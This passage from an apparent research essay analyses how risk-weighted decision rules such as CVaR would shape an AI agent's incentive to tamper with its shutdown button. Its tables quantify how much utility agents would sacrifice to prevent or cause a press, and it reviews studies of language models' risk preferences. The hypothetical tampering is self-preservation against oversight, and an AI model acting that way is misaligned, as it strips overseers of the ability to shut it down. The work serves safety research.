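Training is less direct. Forethought suggests offering an AI choices between lotteries, rewarding the choices that fit a target degree of risk aversion, and then running the chosen lottery and letting the AI spend its winnings. Forethought's target is a concave utility function, but a developer could score the choices with a convex r instead. Most simple choices would fit either one equally well, so the lotteries would have to include pairs like Bob's two coin-toss problems, where his choice switches when the shared payoff changes, which no utility function can reproduce.

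Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward, already has objectives of the right form.

### Conditional value-at-risk

A reinforcement learning agent normally maximizes its average total reward. Some researchers replace the average with a distortion risk measure, which transforms the probability of reaching each level of reward before adding up the levels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) traces these measures to a 1987 paper by Yaari. A distortion risk measure is REU with linear utility, where total reward is the utility and the distortion is r.

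The main example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the measure that Gagne and Dayan's agents use. For the worst share α of outcomes, its risk function is

r(p) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and r(p) = (p − 1 + α)/α otherwise.

At α = 1, CVaR equals expected utility. The agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at a weighted average of its CVaRs over all α from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to α.

This r is convex, but neither strictly convex nor strictly increasing. Suppose again that running is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, and tampering lowers the agent's utility by the same amount whether or not people press the button. The table shows the most utility each agent would give up to tamper.

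| Cut in press probability | EU | r(p) = p² | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.2 | 30 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.05 | 45 | 65 | 50 |

The CVaR agent gives a rare press of the button ten times as much weight as an expected-utility maximizer does. But if it can't bring the probability of a press below 0.1, it has no reason to tamper with the button.

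When running is a gamble, the proof that free tampering always beats Leave needs a strictly convex r. With CVaR, Leave still can't be strictly best, but it can tie. In the database example with α = 0.1, the agent values its situation at 0 for every press probability up to 0.75, because the worst tenth of cases are all failures. Above 0.75, the value rises to 50. Even the slightest loss from tampering would therefore make this agent leave the button alone, unless it can make a press very likely. With α = 0.5, the dip reappears. The value falls in a straight line from 20 to 16.7 at a press probability of 1/6, then rises in a straight line to 50.

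A designer shouldn't rely on the flat stretch, because the same agent is indifferent between a plan that fails half the time and one that fails 15% of the time. It also slows training, because the agent learns only from its worst episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this problem "blindness to success". An obvious fix is to maximize half the CVaR plus half the average. The agent then has a reason to improve its work, but it would also give up as much as 15 to cut the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0.2.

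Developers have also applied CVaR to language models. Ordinary fine-tuning from human feedback maximizes the average score that a reward model gives to the model's responses, while the risk-averse version maximizes the average over the lowest-scoring share α of responses. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose it after training. It performed about as well as models trained separately for each α. However, the only risk this training considers is which response the model happens to produce. It makes the model less likely to give its worst answers, but doesn't obviously teach it to apply the same risk aversion to the uncertain results of an action, such as disabling a button.

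### Whole episodes and single steps

An agent that acts many times can apply CVaR to the total reward of the whole episode (static risk), or afresh at each step to the values it has calculated for the next one (dynamic or nested risk). In a two-step example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the worst half of runs have costs of 2 or 4, so the whole-episode CVaR with α = 0.5 is a cost of 3. The step-by-step CVaR is 4, because it counts only the worse transition at each step. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) describes step-by-step measures as more short-sighted and harder to estimate, and says that people usually care about the risk of the whole process.

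Gagne and Dayan's agent abandoned its plan because of inconsistency over time, which *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes is a well-known problem with whole-episode measures. Rhoda's preferences violate the definition of time consistency in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023). Under that definition, if two prospects are the same until some later time, and the first will then be at least as good as the second whatever happens, the first must not be ranked worse now. Whatever Rhoda learns about her ticket, L2 will then be at least as good as L1, yet she prefers L1 beforehand.

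An agent can optimize the whole-episode measure at the start and then stick to the result, which is resolute choice. For CVaR, there is a neat way to do this. Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for the CVaR of a total reward Z:

CVaR = the maximum over η of η − E[max(η − Z, 0)]/α.

For any fixed threshold η, only shortfalls below η count. The agent is then an EU maximizer whose utility rises with total reward up to η and is flat above it. If it remembers η and its reward so far, it can plan by ordinary backward induction, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Choosing a threshold therefore makes Bob an EU maximizer like Alice, so he never has to act against his own preferences.

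This requires memory. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a small example in which the best policy that ignores history achieves a CVaR of 0.5, while one that uses history achieves 0.75. The choice of what to remember also matters. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that tracking a running risk level instead of a threshold can overestimate a policy's true CVaR, although earlier researchers had claimed that this method, like tracking a threshold, would find the best policy.

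The step-by-step objective resembles sophisticated choice, since both work backwards from the last decision. They still differ. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and then applies r once, to the whole distribution of final outcomes. A step-by-step agent applies r to values that it has already risk-weighted. The end-of-day example, with its safe plan worth 1000 and its bold plan that might double or destroy the work, shows the difference. With α = 0.5, the agent's options have these values:

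| How the agent applies CVaR | Prevent (0.8) | Leave (0.89) | Cause (1) | If nobody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, resolute | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Safe plan |
| Whole episode, sophisticated | 963.6 | 980 | 1000 | Bold plan |
| Whole episode, naive | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Bold plan |
| Step by step | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Bold plan |

Only the sophisticated agent tampers if doing so involves a small loss. The resolute agent's threshold is 1000, so it places no extra value on doubling the work and keeps to the safe plan. The step-by-step agent values running at 1,636, but under these options the button is too likely to be pressed for that figure to affect its choice. If tampering could cut the probability of a press to 0.3, all four agents would choose Prevent.

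Gagne and Dayan call the resolute version precommitted, the naive version fixed and the step-by-step version nested. Training on whole-episode totals is meant to produce the precommitted version, and training on step-by-step values the nested one. Neither common objective is meant to produce the sophisticated agent that gets itself shut down. An engineer could still produce one by accident, by using a whole-episode measure and letting the agent both recalculate its plan as it goes and predict that it will do so.

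An overseer couldn't easily identify an agent's objective from consistent behaviour. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) proves that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given one, one can construct step-by-step risk measures that make the given policy time consistent. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that consistent preferences guarantee consistent behaviour only when the best policy is unique, and an agent with a flat stretch in its r will often have several policies tied for best.

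### Measured probability weighting in language models

Nobody designed today's language models to follow a risk function, but they may have learned one from human text. Researchers usually test for this with prospect theory, a psychological model of how people choose. For gambles with only gains, its weighting function w plays the same role as r. A gamble with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse outcome plus w(p) times the difference between the two values, where p is the probability of the better outcome. Unlike REU, prospect theory treats losses separately from gains.

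Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established experiment on people, and sampled each choice 256 times. They fitted

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

along with parameters for the curvature of utility and for loss aversion. If γ = 1, there is no distortion, and a γ below 1 gives the usual human curve, steep near 0 and 1. The last column of the table applies each curve to a button, and gives the most that an agent would give up to remove a 10% chance of a press if running is worth 100 and shutdown 0.

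| | Fitted γ | Would give up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (poor fit) | 0.75 | 18.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.81 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (poor fit) | 0.90 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 24.3 |

GPT-5-Mini's curve is close to p². It gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.82 and a 50% chance a weight of 0.21, where p² gives 0.81 and 0.25. The curve suggests a moderately risk-avoidant agent, but Wang and colleagues had disabled reasoning in the open models and forbidden the other two to calculate expected values, so the curves describe models that were kept from working out expected values. When they replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly likely", matched to the probabilities each model took them to mean, γ rose for most models.

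Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three basic pairs of gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and the explanation they asked for. They also either stated the probabilities or showed a history of past payoffs. Order and framing hardly affected models trained for mathematical reasoning, which chose much as a maximizer of expected payoff would. Conversational models were far more erratic. GPT-4.1's fitted γ was 2.17 with stated probabilities and 0.74 with histories, so the direction of the distortion reversed.

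These fits are weak evidence about r. Similar values of γ went with very different behaviour. With stated probabilities, γ was between 0.81 and 0.84 for the leading reasoning models and 0.79 for people, but the models' choices correlated with expected-payoff maximization at 0.86 or more, and people's at only 0.14. Using a slightly different version of the fitted model also changed the human estimate of γ from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise.

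Other studies disagree about whether prospect theory fits. It was the best-fitting theory for eight of nine language models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), while *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither it nor expected utility captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the pattern depended on the scenario's wording.

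The newest models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between various sure amounts and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's full-size models valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens in the GPT-4.1 generation and 9.49 in the GPT-5.6 generation. The second figure counts as risk neutral on the study's whole-token scale. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² would value the gamble at 5. Changes in wording and layout barely affected the valuations of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its valuation shifted by up to 1.46 tokens.

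Because every gamble was 50/50, these results could reveal r only at a probability of 0.5, and only if utility is linear. When the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to valuing gambles about 8% below their average payoff, and Opus 5 went from about 5% below to 15% below. This is some evidence that utility isn't linear, since linear utility with a fixed r would give the same percentage at every scale.

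### Risk attitudes and shutdown

No published study appears to measure both a model's probability weighting and whether it tampers with a shutdown button. Dhoot and colleagues came closest. They trained four models to be risk-averse, then gave the models a questionnaire on "survival instinct". The scores moved in different directions across models, while a preference for immediate reward rose in all four. But the training targeted concave utility rather than probability weighting, and the questionnaire didn't test whether the models would try to disable a shutdown button.

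*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) asks models to pick 1, 2 or 3, with that many points as the reward, and warns that picking 3 will shut them down for a stated time. This tests whether a model will give up points to avoid shutdown, but the shutdown is certain, so the choice provides no evidence about r. Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future work whether their risk profiles predict unsafe behaviour.

A study could test a model's risk attitude and its shutdown behavior together by giving it an uncertain task, a shutdown outcome ranked between success and failure, and a way to change the probability that the button is pressed. An expected-utility maximizer would move that probability in the same direction whatever its starting value. A model with a convex risk function might lower the probability if it started low and raise it if it started high.

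Neth also credits a referee with a more basic doubt. Nothing in current approaches, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule like maximizing REU. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that such rules can describe AI agents. The doubt applies equally to maximizing expected utility, so it gives no reason to prefer either theory as a description of these models.

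The rule might instead be in a model's written reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk neutral because they calculate the expected value. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason first or see the options side by side. A model that had learned to calculate a risk-weighted sum would be an REU agent whenever it did that calculation. It might not do it when deciding whether to touch its own shutdown button, where nobody has listed the outcomes or their probabilities.
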